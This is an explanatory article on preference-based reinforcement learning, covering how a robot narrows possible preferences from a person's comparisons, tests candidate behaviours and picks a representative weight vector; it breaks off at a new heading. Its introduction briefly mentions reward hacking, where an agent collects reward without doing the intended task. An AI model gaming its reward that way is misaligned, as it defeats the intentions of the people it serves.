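# How robots choose policies when preferences are known only through constraints

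## From a person's comparisons to a set of possible preferences

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for teaching a robot or software agent how to behave from a person's judgements that one piece of behaviour is better than another. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation, and the agent looks for the way of acting that collects the highest total. In the preference-based version, nobody writes the reward function. Instead, the person compares examples of the robot's behaviour, and each comparison rules out some of the preferences she might have had. Many candidate preferences can remain even after a few dozen comparisons, and the robot still has to act. There are several methods for choosing what it should do, and they can recommend different behaviours from the same comparisons.

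### Why a person may be able to compare and do little else

Reward functions are hard to write well. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) lists reward hacking among the difficulties, where the agent collects reward without doing the intended task. The usual alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function from an expert's demonstrations of the task. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) gives reasons why this often works poorly. Robot arms with many joints are hard to steer by remote control, and a good demonstration may require expertise that the user lacks. People also have habits that differ from what they want. Bıyık cites work by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people would like an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

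*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by a harder case, swarm robotics, which relies on large numbers of small and possibly unreliable robots. The behaviour that matters is the group's. A person can hardly put herself in the place of one such robot, and she usually does not know what it should do. The problem resembles designing an ant so that the colony gets a job done. Simulation is of limited help because the computation it needs grows faster than the size of the swarm, and because manufacturing tolerances make the individual robots differ. But she can still watch two behaviours and say which was better. The robot produces these behaviours itself, so it is physically able to perform them, which a human demonstration does not guarantee.

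The resulting method runs in a loop. As Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, describe it, the loop has three steps. The robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks the new demonstration against the best one she has seen so far, and the robot then trains itself: it updates its model of her preferences and searches for a new policy that should do better. (The 2011 paper counts four steps, because it separates the learning from the search. There the expert also ranks each newcomer against all the earlier policies.)

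In the 2011 experiments, a robot with eight infrared sensors took an average of 39 demonstrations to reach the target zone in a simulated maze. A search that used the expert's preferences directly, without learning a model of them, needed 140. The expert was a coded rule that preferred whichever run came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The experiments therefore measured how many answers the method needs, but not how reliably a person would give them.

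### Behaviours as lists of numbers

A trajectory is the sequence of states the robot passes through and actions it takes in one run. A policy is the rule that produces trajectories by selecting an action in each state. In the maze, the policy was a small neural network. To reason about preferences, the robot needs a numerical description of each trajectory, called its feature vector.

Akrour and colleagues (2011) obtained their features from the robot's own log. The robot records its sensor readings and motor commands at every time step, and a clustering algorithm groups similar records together. Each group is a "sensori-motor state", and the feature vector lists the share of time the robot spent in each. This requires no knowledge of the environment. When the robot later discovers a new state, older trajectories get a zero in that position. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free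 Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead add up features of the visited states, with later states counting for less. Bıyık allows any function of the whole trajectory, assuming the robot knows that function.

The parameters of a network are a poor way to describe the behaviour it generates. A tiny change in them can make the robot turn right instead of left in front of an obstacle, and the rest of the run then differs completely. In the maze experiment, a learner that worked from the network's 121 parameters made very little progress.

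The next ingredient is utility, the number that stands for how much the person likes a behaviour. The simplest model is linear. For a feature vector u and a weight vector w,

U(u) = w · u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_D u_D,

where D is the number of features. With time shares as features, each weight is the worth of spending the whole run in the corresponding state. A weight vector is thus one complete hypothesis about what the person wants.

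A policy also needs a value, but it may produce different trajectories on different days because sensors are noisy and other robots get in the way. Its value is the average utility of the trajectories it generates. Since utility is linear in the features, this average equals the utility of the average feature vector, E[w · u] = w · E[u], so a single feature vector can also represent a policy. Wirth and colleagues point out that a trajectory's features can be computed from a record of it, whereas a policy's average features depend on how the environment responds.

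### What an answer rules out

Suppose the person has watched two behaviours with feature vectors u and v and prefers u. If her utility is linear with weights w, then w · u is at least as large as w · v. Moving everything to one side gives

w · (u − v) ≥ 0.

The robot knows u and v because it has performed both behaviours, so the only unknown is w. The weight vectors for which w · (u − v) equals zero form a flat surface through the origin, which is a line if there are two weights and a plane if there are three. Someone whose preferences lie on that surface is indifferent between the two behaviours. The surface divides the space in half, and the person's answer determines which half the robot keeps as possible values of w. The inequality that defines this half-space is a preference constraint. The 2021 paper *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* derives the half-space in this way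 from a single choice between two paths.

After several answers, the person's weights must satisfy all the constraints, so they lie where the half-spaces overlap. This overlap is called the version space or feasible set. If two weight vectors satisfy every constraint, so does any mixture of them, and so does either one multiplied by a positive number. The version space is therefore a convex cone with its tip at the origin. Each further answer either cuts a piece off the cone or leaves it unchanged.

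How fast the cone shrinks depends on the questions. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) proves that randomly drawn constraints reduce the remaining ambiguity exponentially. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, tested several kinds of feedback with five queries each. Demonstrations left the smallest region, because a demonstration implies many inequalities while a comparison implies only one. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region because they can rank any two trajectories.

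Some ambiguity can remain no matter how many comparisons a person answers. Larian and colleagues prove that if the feature differences in one environment don't cover a direction that those in another do, unlimited feedback in the first environment cannot determine the weights in that direction. Time shares are a simple example of features that leave a direction uncovered. They add up to one in every trajectory, so raising all the weights by the same amount raises the utility of every behaviour equally and changes no comparison.

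The same holds for scale. Doubling all the weights doubles every utility but leaves every ranking unchanged, so, as *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) puts it, only the direction of the weight vector matters. The robot can find which weights fit the answers without fixing a scale. But because the cone extends without limit, no uniform average over it exists, and the lowest utility of a behaviour over the whole cone is always either zero or minus infinity. Somebody has to fix a scale before the robot can average over the version space or look for the worst case in it.

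Papers limit the weights in different ways. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* places them on the unit sphere, so that every weight vector has length one. Larian and colleagues allow any length up to one, and Wirth and colleagues, in one version of their method, keep each weight between −1 and 1. In a case study with three features, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) uses only the part of the sphere where no weight is negative, and approximates it with 1,371 points. Except where they restrict signs, these limits don't affect which directions the person's answers rule out. They can affect an average over hypotheses, because they determine how large the utilities under one hypothesis are compared with those under another.

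### An example with one unknown

A small case shows all of this in numbers. A robot can spend its time in state 1, in state 2 or in a neutral state. The neutral state has weight zero, which removes the freedom to raise all the weights together. State 1 has weight a and state 2 has weight 1 − a, so the two add up to one, and this fixes the scale. Suppose also that the person likes neither state less than the neutral one. Then a lies between 0 and 1, and a single number describes her preferences completely. The robot has four behaviours:

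| Behaviour | Share in state 1 | Share in state 2 | Share in neutral state | Utility | Utility if a = 1/3 | Utility if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | a | 1/3 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − a | 2/3 | 0 |
| H | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| V | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | (1 − a)/2 | 1/3 | 0 |

The person compares V and A and prefers A. A's feature vector minus V's is (1, −1/2, −1/2). The dot product of this difference with the weights (a, 1 − a, 0) must be at least zero, so a − (1 − a)/2 ≥ 0, which simplifies to a ≥ 1/3. This one answer removes a third of the original range, leaving a version space from a = 1/3 to a = 1.

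A is now the incumbent, the best behaviour she has seen, but it has only beaten V. If a is 0.4, she would like B and H better than A, but she has not yet had a chance to say so.

If the first question had compared H with V, the answer would have excluded no part of the range, because H is at least as good as V for every a between 0 and 1. Comparing A with H would have shown whether a is above or below 1/2. Comparing A with B would have shown the same thing, because A − H is half of A − B.

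For each of the four behaviours, the robot has a policy that always produces it, so we can treat behaviours and policies as the same here. But a policy can also mix behaviours. One that tosses a coin at the start and then performs either A or B has the same average feature vector as H, and therefore the same value, even though it never produces H.

### What the model takes for granted

The linear form limits which preferences the model can represent. Suppose a person enjoys variety and prefers H to both A and B. Her answers would require both a and 1 − a to be below 1/2, which is impossible. Her preferences are consistent, but the model can't represent a liking for variety. An extra feature, such as how often the robot switches between states, would fix this, because utility has to be linear only in the chosen features. Wirth and colleagues note that in a discrete world, a table with one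 feature per state makes the linear function exact rather than approximate. This holds for any reward that depends only on the state, so it doesn't cover a reward for variety.

Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a second line of work that replaces the weighted sum with a deep neural network, which has made it possible to tackle harder robotic tasks and Atari games. The disadvantage here is that a preference no longer cuts the space of network parameters along a flat surface, so there is generally no convex cone to work with.

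A related assumption is that the features record everything the person cares about. Time shares discard order, so a run that visits state 1 and then state 2 looks the same as its reverse. Akrour and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that an expert may like or dislike a trajectory because of some fragment of it. Sensors also limit what the features can record. The infrared sensors in the maze had a range of six centimetres, so all places far from a wall looked alike to the robot. When two behaviours that the person can tell apart have identical feature vectors, u − v is zero and the constraint becomes 0 ≥ 0, so the robot learns nothing from her answer, however strong her preference.

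The model also requires consistent answers. A single mistaken answer can remove her actual weights from the version space, and later answers can't restore them. Akrour and colleagues grant that real answers are likely to be noisy, but argue that there are always few rankings compared with the number of sensori-motor states, so one may assume the version space is not empty. But a version space can contain many weight vectors and still lack the right one. Methods that allow for mistakes model each answer probabilistically, and the hard inequality is the limiting case in which the person never errs.

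### Carrying out a policy and showing a behaviour

Once the robot has a version space, it faces two decisions that are easy to confuse. It has to choose a policy to carry out, which should be judged by the utility the person gets from it. While she is still willing to answer, it also has to choose the next behaviour to show her. Her answer usually shrinks the version space and may also lead to a better incumbent.

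In the example, a robot that must act at once must choose between A, B and H. V is ruled out because H is better everywhere in the version space. H is worth 1/2 whatever the person wants, while A could be worth anything from 1/3 to 1 and B anything from 0 to 2/3. A robot that may ask first can show the person B. If a is 1, B is worthless to her as the robot's long-term policy, but seeing it once still lets her settle whether a is above or below 1/2.

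The two decisions are connected, because a question is only worth asking if it improves what the robot does afterwards. Akrour and colleagues say that their goal is a competent policy and that an accurate model of the expert's utility is a means to it. A poor choice of what to show the expert can waste most of her effort. In a grid world with lava, Larian and colleagues found that random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched. Lava contact had by far the heaviest weight in the true reward, so many of the comparisons were uninformative.

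The 2011 version of preference-based policy learning used a rule of thumb to choose which behaviour to show. It fitted one weight vector to the person's answers and picked the candidate with the highest sum of estimated utility and a bonus for being unlike earlier behaviours. The bonus was necessary because the fitted vector gave zero weight to every state the robot had not yet visited, so reaching a new state added nothing to a candidate's estimated utility. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues replaced this rule with a criterion that uses the whole version space, which still includes weight vectors that value unvisited states.

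## How one candidate behaviour is assessed against the set

Criteria that use the whole version space differ in how they combine its many hypotheses into one verdict. Some facts about a candidate hold under every criterion because they follow from the person's answers alone. The robot can work out how good or bad the candidate could be for her, and whether she must prefer it to some other behaviour or only might.

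### The range of utilities

To find the lowest utility that a behaviour with feature vector u can have over the version space, the robot solves

minimise w · u, subject to w · (uᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0 for every answer i,

together with the limits that fix the scale of the weights. Here uᵢ is the behaviour she preferred in comparison i, and vᵢ is the one she rejected. Maximising instead of minimising gives the highest value. If the scale limits are also linear, this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly even with thousands of unknowns. The extreme values always occur at corners of the version space. In the example the corners are a = 1/3 and a = 1. V, for instance, is worth 1/3 at the first and nothing at the second, so it ranges from 0 to 1/3, while B ranges from 0 to 2/3.

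If the weight vectors must have length one, the version space is curved and the program is no longer linear. This affects the ranges, but any test that depends only on whether one behaviour beats another can use any convenient scale.

Utility ranges are not enough to compare two behaviours, because both have to be evaluated under the same hypothesis about the person. V's utility is exactly half of B's for every value of a, so she can never prefer V, even though their ranges overlap. The overlap is between B's low values and V's high ones, which belong to different hypotheses.

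### Necessary and possible preference

A behaviour is necessarily preferred to another if it wins under every weight vector in the version space, and possibly preferred if it wins under at least one. Ties need a convention, because B and V both have zero value if a = 1, and A and V tie if a = 1/3. A behaviour can reasonably count as necessarily preferred if it never loses and sometimes wins. Under that convention, both B and A are necessarily preferred to V.

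Two linear programs compare any pair u and v by finding the minimum and maximum of w · (u − v) over the version space. If the minimum is at least zero and the maximum is positive, u is necessarily preferred. If the minimum is negative and the maximum is positive, each behaviour is possibly preferred to the other, and the answers so far leave the comparison open. The comparisons of B and H against A are both open. The difference in utility is 1 − 2a for B against A, which runs from 1/3 down to −1, and 1/2 − a for H against A, which runs from 1/6 down to −1/2.

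A necessary preference can hold between behaviours the person has never seen. For example, behaviour G spends half its time in state 1 and the rest in the neutral state, while another behaviour spends a quarter of its time in state 2 and the rest in the neutral state. G's utility minus the other's is a/2 − (1 − a)/4, which is half the difference between A and V. The person has said that she prefers A to V, so she must also prefer G to the other behaviour. In general, the robot can multiply known inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them to get another preference it can rely on. Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that every necessary preference arises in this way.

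### Whether a candidate could be the best

A behaviour is possibly optimal if, for at least one weight vector in the version space, no other available behaviour is better. To test this, the robot looks for the weight vector most favourable to the candidate:

maximise t, subject to w · (u − v) ≥ t for every other behaviour v,

with the same constraints on w as before. The number t is the candidate's lead over its strongest rival. A positive maximum means that the candidate is strictly best for someone whose answers would have been the same. If the maximum is zero, it can only tie for first place, and if the maximum is negative, it is never best.

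| Behaviour | Lowest utility | Highest utility | Beats A when | Largest lead over strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1 | – | 1/2, at a = 1 |
| B | 0 | 2/3 | a < 1/2 | 1/6, at a = 1/3 |
| H | 1/2 | 1/2 | a < 1/2 | 0, at a = 1/2 |
| V | 0 | 1/3 | never | −1/4, at a = 1/2 |

H's features are the average of A's and B's, so its utility is always halfway between theirs and H is never strictly best. A robot that knew a exactly would never need H. While a is uncertain, H has the advantage of a guaranteed utility of 1/2, which the test doesn't measure.

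The robot can safely drop V because its maximum lead is negative. Whenever this is true of a candidate, linear programming theory guarantees that some random mixture of the other behaviours beats it under every consistent weight vector. For V, one such mixture performs A a quarter of the time and B otherwise. The mixture's average utility is 3/4 − a/2 and V's is 1/2 − a/2, so the mixture is ahead by 1/4 whatever the person wants.

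A candidate behaviour has to be checked against all its rivals together, not just one at a time. Suppose H were unavailable and a behaviour spent 45% of its time in each of the two states and 10% in the neutral one. It is always worth 0.45. A loses to it when a is below 0.45, and B loses to it when a is above 0.55, so neither is necessarily preferred to it. Yet A or B is always worth at least 1/2, so the behaviour is never optimal. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) gives a geometric test that catches such cases. The test takes the differences between the candidate and each rival, and checks whether the cone they generate contains a nonzero direction that no consistent preference favours. The paper presents this as equivalent to checking each difference separately, but the 45% behaviour passes the separate checks and fails the cone test.

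### How a candidate splits the version space

When the robot considers showing a new behaviour, it compares that behaviour with the incumbent. Akrour and colleagues describe how the candidate divides the version space into a challenger part, where it beats the incumbent, and the remainder, where the incumbent stays ahead. The robot then keeps the part that agrees with the person's answer.

With A as the incumbent, B's challenger part runs from a = 1/3 to a = 1/2. That is a quarter of the version space (1/6 out of 2/3) if all values of a count equally. H has the same challenger part. V's challenger part is empty because she has already rejected V in favour of A.

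The figure of a quarter depends on how the robot measures the set. If it weighted all directions of the weight vector equally, instead of all values of a, the challenger part would be about 29% of the version space. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, warn against reading the volume of a half-space as the probability that the person prefers the corresponding path. They initially give each side of any comparison a probability of one half. This is a convention for ignorance about a single pair and can't come from one measure over the weights. Before the first answer, it would give probability one half to a being above 1/3 and also to a being above 1/2, so the values in between would have probability zero.

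Akrour and colleagues describe how balanced a split is using the splitting index, a concept from active learning, the study of how a learner should choose questions. They describe the index as the relative size of the smaller part. It is 1/4 for B and H, and the ideal is 1/2, where either answer removes half of the hypotheses.

The original definition, in Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005), applies to classifiers, which assign each data point one of two labels. It counts pairs of hypotheses because the paper assumes no measure over the set of hypotheses, and without one "half of the version space" has no meaning. The distance between two classifiers is the share of the data on which they disagree, and a pair further apart than the target accuracy ε still has to be separated. A query ρ-splits a collection of pairs if each of the two possible answers eliminates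 at least a fraction ρ of them. A pair is eliminated if the answer rules out at least one of its members. A set of hypotheses is (ρ, ε, τ)-splittable if, for every finite collection of pairs from the set, at least a share τ of the data points ρ-split the pairs that are more than ε apart.

Counting pairs gives different numbers from comparing sizes. We can take many evenly spaced values of a from the version space and, for simplicity, count all pairs, however close. If the person prefers B to A, about 1/16 of the pairs survive, because both members must lie in the quarter below 1/2. If she prefers A, about 9/16 survive. Either answer therefore eliminates at least about 7/16 of the pairs, although the smaller part contains only a quarter of the hypotheses.

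The index governs how many answers a learner needs. Dasgupta proved that if a set of hypotheses isn't splittable at a given ρ and τ, any learner needs at least 1/ρ labels or 1/τ unlabelled points for some targets in it. A procedure that roughly matches this bound uses about d/ρ labels, where d measures the complexity of the class of classifiers, but it is too slow to run in practice. For a threshold on a line, ρ is 1/2 and the learner can use binary search. At the other extreme, if each of many hypotheses differs from a common default on its own small part of the data, a query can rule out only one of them.

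The robot in the example also has a single unknown on a line, but it can't use binary search if every comparison includes A. Halving the range from 1/3 to 1 requires a cut at 2/3. Any behaviour that beats A must make up in state 2 for the time it gives up in state 1, and since the time shares add up to one, it can't do so when a is above 1/2. The most even cut available against A is therefore at 1/2, which leaves a quarter of the range on one side. Comparing G with B would cut the range in half, because G is worth a/2 and B is worth 1 − a. But A is necessarily preferred to G, so the robot would be using a question on a behaviour it will never choose to carry out.

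Balance also doesn't measure how much the person gains from the new behaviour. B and H split the version space identically, but in the challenger part B is worth between 1/2 and 2/3, while H is worth only 1/2. The expected utility of selection, the criterion that Akrour and colleagues approximate, accounts for this difference.

### Close weights and close behaviours

An answer can shrink the version space considerably without bringing the robot closer to a decision. Before the person compared V with A, behaviour B was best if *a* was below 1/2, and behaviour A was best if *a* was above 1/2. Her answer removed a third of the hypotheses, but values of *a* on both sides of 1/2 remain, so either behaviour might still be best.

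Distance between weight vectors is misleading for the same reason. Suppose the true value of a is 1. Estimates of 0.51 and 0.49 are almost equally far from it, but a robot with the first estimate performs A and obtains the full utility of 1, while a robot with the second performs B and obtains nothing.

Wilde and colleagues applied their 2019 method to an industrial site where a user marks one-way roads, speed-limit zones and areas to avoid, and the robot learns how much extra travel time each rule is worth to her. The method builds on the observation that many different weight vectors lead the planner to the same path. They call two weight vectors equivalent if the same path is optimal for both, and the equivalence region of a weight vector is the set of all those equivalent to it. In the example, A's region runs from 1/2 to 1, B's runs from 0 to 1/2, and H's is the single point 1/2.

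Dividing a continuous set of hypotheses into regions gives a finite list, but the list can be long. Wilde and colleagues found that the regions vary drastically in volume, and they proved that even counting the different optimal paths is #P-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. In practice, they sample weights and keep the regions that the samples fall in.

Working with whole regions also discards information. If a comparison cuts through a region, their model treats both answers as equally likely for that region. In the example, the comparison of V with A cuts B's original region at 1/3. If A and B start with equal probability and the person never errs, her answer raises the probability that A is best to 2/3. A uniform measure over a gives 3/4, because it excludes the lower part of B's region, which her answer ruled out.

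### Weight error and path error

To compare the two kinds of distance, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, define two errors. Let w* be the person's true weights, w the robot's estimate and P the path that is optimal under w. Their model uses costs instead of utilities, so lower is better:

weight error = ½ (1 − w · w* / (‖w‖ ‖w*‖))

path error = c(P, w*) / c*(w*) − 1

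The fraction in the weight error is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. In the path error, c(P, w*) is the cost of path P under the person's own weights, and c*(w*) is the cost of the path that is best for her. With a = 1 in the example, the estimates 0.51 and 0.49 have weight errors of about 0.14 and 0.15, but the robot loses none of the achievable utility with 0.51 and all of it with 0.49.

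The paper illustrates the difference with a simulated car driving near another vehicle on a three-lane road. Four features describe a path: the car's heading, how well it stays in its lane, its speed and its distance from the other vehicle. Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 weight vectors at random and computed the weight error and path error for each. The weight errors were spread evenly, but the path errors clustered around a few values, as if the car had only a handful of paths to choose from, although its actions could vary continuously. Some of the clustering may come from the computation. The experiments used a numerical solver to search for each optimal path and replaced its result when a shared table of pre-sampled paths contained a better one, which would make some of the results coincide.

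The researchers also tested which error better predicts how the robot will do in a new situation. They generated 40 simulated users with 200 estimates of each user's weights, measured both errors in one driving scenario, and computed the path errors in five others where the second vehicle started differently. Path error in the original scenario had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the new ones, compared with 0.28 for weight error. With a longer list of features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. In a third experiment, where a mobile robot crossed a site with 18 marked areas, neither error predicted how it would do in new situations. Each feature concerned one area, so a good route between two points revealed little about the areas on other routes.

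Path error measures performance on particular tasks and applies to other tasks only if they involve the same features. It requires the true weights, as does the similar measure in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, so researchers can compute it in simulation but not for a real user.

Two weight vectors with the same best behaviour can rank the other behaviours differently. B is best at both a = 0.2 and a = 0.4, but V ranks above A at one value and below it at the other. Whether this matters depends on what the robot will use the weights for. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer choose when weight vectors count as equivalent, such as when they rank trajectories the same way or predict the same answers. They point out that a weight which affects only a few trajectories matters little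 for comparing trajectories in general, but a method designed to estimate all the weights precisely treats it the same as any other.

Rankings are practical because they can be compared without computing an optimal policy. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, introduced by Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measures how closely a reward function's ranking agrees with a person's, so it works without the true reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it because finding optimal policies was intractable in its environments. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) also avoids training a policy, by using a distance between reward functions called EPIC. This distance is unaffected by positive rescaling and certain other changes that leave the optimal policy the same, and a small distance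 from the true reward predicts that the resulting policy will lose little.

### Preferences that the data cannot separate

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the ambiguity that remains, however much data is available, when a robot infers a reward function by observing someone's policy. If two reward functions have the same optimal policy, watching a person act optimally can't reveal which one she has, so her reward function is only partially identifiable from that source of data.

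A person's comparisons between behaviours can distinguish values of a that her choices alone don't. An observer who sees only that she always chooses B can't tell whether a is 0.2 or 0.4, but can find out by asking her to compare V and A. Comparisons among the four behaviours in the example still can't distinguish every value. Each has its turning point at 0, 1/3, 1/2 or 1, so no answer can separate a = 0.6 from a = 0.9.

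Whether such ambiguity is a problem depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate note that a robot that only imitates someone doesn't need her true preferences, as long as the inferred ones help it imitate her, but that getting them right is crucial for understanding what she wants. For a robot that only has to act, the ambiguity matters if two indistinguishable hypotheses recommend different policies. This never happens among the four behaviours, because hypotheses that agree on every comparison also agree on which behaviour is best.

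That guarantee no longer holds when the available behaviours change. Suppose the robot moves to a site where it must spend at least as much time in the neutral state as in state 1. A and H become impossible, and G takes their place. B is worth more than G if a is 0.6 (0.4 against 0.3), but less if a is 0.9 (0.1 against 0.45). The robot now needs to know whether a is above 2/3, which it could not have learned from any comparison among the original four behaviours.

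## Letting one weight vector stand for the whole set

Planning methods usually require one reward function, but a version space contains infinitely many. A robot can instead pick a single weight vector, called a representative weight vector, and plan as if it were the person's own. If the robot maximises expected utility, one particular representative always leads to the same decision as the whole set. This is not guaranteed under other criteria, and other representatives can lead to different decisions.

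### Why the average is enough for expected utility

A behaviour's expected utility is its utility averaged over the version space. Taking an average requires a measure, which fixes how much each weight vector counts. Once the designer has chosen one, the expected utility of a behaviour with feature vector u is

E[w · u] = E[w₁u₁ + … + w_D u_D] = E[w₁]u₁ + … + E[w_D]u_D = E[w] · u.

The features are the same under every hypothesis, so they factor out of the average, and the expected utility of u equals its utility at the average weight vector E[w], which is the centroid of the version space. Ranking behaviours by expected utility is therefore the same as ranking them by their utility at the centroid. This also holds for policies, with the average feature vector in place of u, as long as the randomness in the robot's runs is independent of what the person wants.

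If all values of a between 1/3 and 1 count equally, the centroid in the example is a = 2/3. At that point, A is worth 2/3, H 1/2, B 1/3 and V 1/6, so the robot should perform A.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove the result for a robot that wants to keep its average shortfall from the best policy as small as possible. For a policy π, that shortfall is

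E[ max over π′ of U(π′) − U(π) ] = E[ max over π′ of U(π′) ] − E[U(π)].

The first term on the right is what a robot that knew the person's weights would obtain on average. It does not depend on π, so minimising the average shortfall means maximising E[U(π)]. By linearity, this is the same as maximising utility under the average weight vector. Lazzati and Metelli credit the argument to a theorem in Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. In the example, the first term is 17/24, or about 0.71. The average shortfalls are 1/24 for A, 5/24 for H, 9/24 for B and 13/24 for V, so the ranking is unchanged.

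The proof holds for any set of available policies. Lazzati and Metelli use it for a robot that must also stay within a cost budget, taking both maxima only over policies within that budget. The proof also doesn't depend on how the robot obtained its version space, so the result applies equally to comparisons and demonstrations.

The robot can draw a few thousand weight vectors from the version space, average them and plan once, instead of planning for each vector. If each weight in this average is within ε of its value in the true centroid, and the features are time shares that add up to one, then each policy's estimated expected utility is also within ε of its correct value. The policy that looks best can therefore fall short of the true best by at most 2ε.

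### Where the shortcut fails

The proof needs utility to be linear in whatever the robot averages. If a person's utility comes from a neural network, the robot can average the rewards that different networks assign to each situation, but not the networks' parameters, because a network with averaged parameters computes a different function.

The criterion also has to be a plain average. Suppose the robot could show the person both A and B and then perform whichever she prefers. Averaged over the version space, the better of the two is worth 17/24, but at the centroid the better option is A, which is worth 2/3. The average of a maximum is never smaller than the maximum at the average, and it is larger whenever the hypotheses disagree about which option is better. A robot that plans for the centroid therefore assigns no value to offering her a choice. The same problem arises when a robot expects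 to learn more before committing, because its later decision will depend on what it learns.

Taking a minimum causes a similar failure. A's lowest utility over the version space is 1/3 and H's is 1/2, so a robot that maximizes worst-case utility chooses H over A. The centroid gives A a utility of 2/3, from which the robot cannot recover the 1/3. The shortfall calculation also contained a maximum, but it dropped out because it did not involve the policy being evaluated.

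Choosing by the centroid can also give a different answer from counting how many weight vectors in the set rank each behaviour higher. A behaviour can have higher expected utility than its rival and still lose under most of those vectors, if it loses narrowly and wins by a lot.

### Any vector that fits the answers

The simplest way to choose a representative is to take any weight vector that satisfies the constraints. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most existing methods for learning rewards do this. They object that the resulting policy is not guaranteed to be good, and that these methods don't estimate how much the person could lose under it.

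In the example, a = 0.4 is consistent with the person's answer and would lead the robot to perform B, which has half the expected utility of A. If the robot picked a value at random from the version space, the value would be below 1/2 a quarter of the time, and the robot would then perform B. Its average utility would be 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/12, compared with 2/3 if it always performed A.

A weight vector can satisfy every constraint and still be useless for choosing a policy. The zero vector satisfies every constraint of the form w · (u − v) ≥ 0, but it makes every policy optimal. Lazzati and Metelli use a reward of this kind to show how bad an arbitrary choice can be. In their construction, the data already establish that a certain policy is optimal for the person. A reward that makes every policy optimal also fits the data, but a planner using it may choose a policy that is worth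 nothing to her. With a reward that makes only the known policy optimal, the planner would have chosen that policy and she would have lost nothing.

An arbitrary choice is harmless if every consistent reward leads to the same decision. Lazzati and Metelli note that this was true of the imitation tasks that many of these methods were designed for. The difficulty appeared when people reused the learned rewards in new environments.

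A simulation in the same paper shows how large the uncertainty can be. A simulated person, Alice, assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of object on a three-lane road. The learner estimates how much more she likes a policy that always steers right than one that always steers left. It has one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three comparisons between trajectories. Under the rewards that fit this information, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02, so she could prefer either policy. The true difference was 0.39. A learner that reports the midpoint, 0.2, can be wrong by at most 0.82, while one that uses an arbitrary reward that fits the information can be wrong by up to 1.64.

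### Vectors with room to spare

A more careful choice is a vector that satisfies all the answers comfortably. The ranking support vector machine finds one by solving

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to w · (uᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every answer i,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. If every ξᵢ is zero, each preferred behaviour beats the rejected one by at least 1. The ξᵢ allow the program to fall short of this, at a price that C sets. Akrour and colleagues used C = 100, which makes violations expensive.

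The program finds the max-margin vector by looking for the shortest vector that gives a utility gap of at least 1 on every answer. Lengthening a vector increases all its utility gaps in proportion, so vectors have to be compared by their smallest gap relative to their length. With the smallest gap fixed at 1, the shortest vector has the largest ratio.

In the example, the only answer has the feature difference (1, −1/2, −1/2). The max-margin vector is this difference divided by its squared length, which gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Adding 1/3 to every weight changes no comparison and makes the neutral state worth zero again, giving (1, 0, 0), so a = 1. The program gives state 2 the same weight as the neutral state because V contained equal amounts of both and nothing else distinguished them. This vector leads to A, as the centroid does, but it gives B a value of zero, although B might be worth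 as much as 2/3.

The solution is always a weighted sum of the feature differences in the person's answers. A state that appears in none of the behaviours she has compared has a zero in every difference, so its weight is zero. The 2011 method therefore needed a separate bonus for behaviours that reach new states.

A closely related representative is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the version space. It is the weight vector that can move furthest in every direction before it contradicts an answer. Writing dᵢ for the difference uᵢ − vᵢ, the robot finds it by solving

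maximise ρ, subject to w · dᵢ ≥ ρ‖dᵢ‖ for every answer i,

and it also keeps w at least ρ away from the limits that fix the scale. If those limits are linear, this is a linear program. The quantity w · dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖ is the distance from w to the surface where the person would be indifferent between the two behaviours.

The support vector machine requires the same minimum utility gap for every answer, while the ball requires the same minimum distance from every surface. They give the same direction for w if all the feature differences are equally long and the only other limit is on the length of w. When the lengths differ, the support vector machine stays further from the surfaces of comparisons between similar behaviours, because w must make a larger angle with a surface to produce the same gap if dᵢ is short.

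### Centres of the whole set

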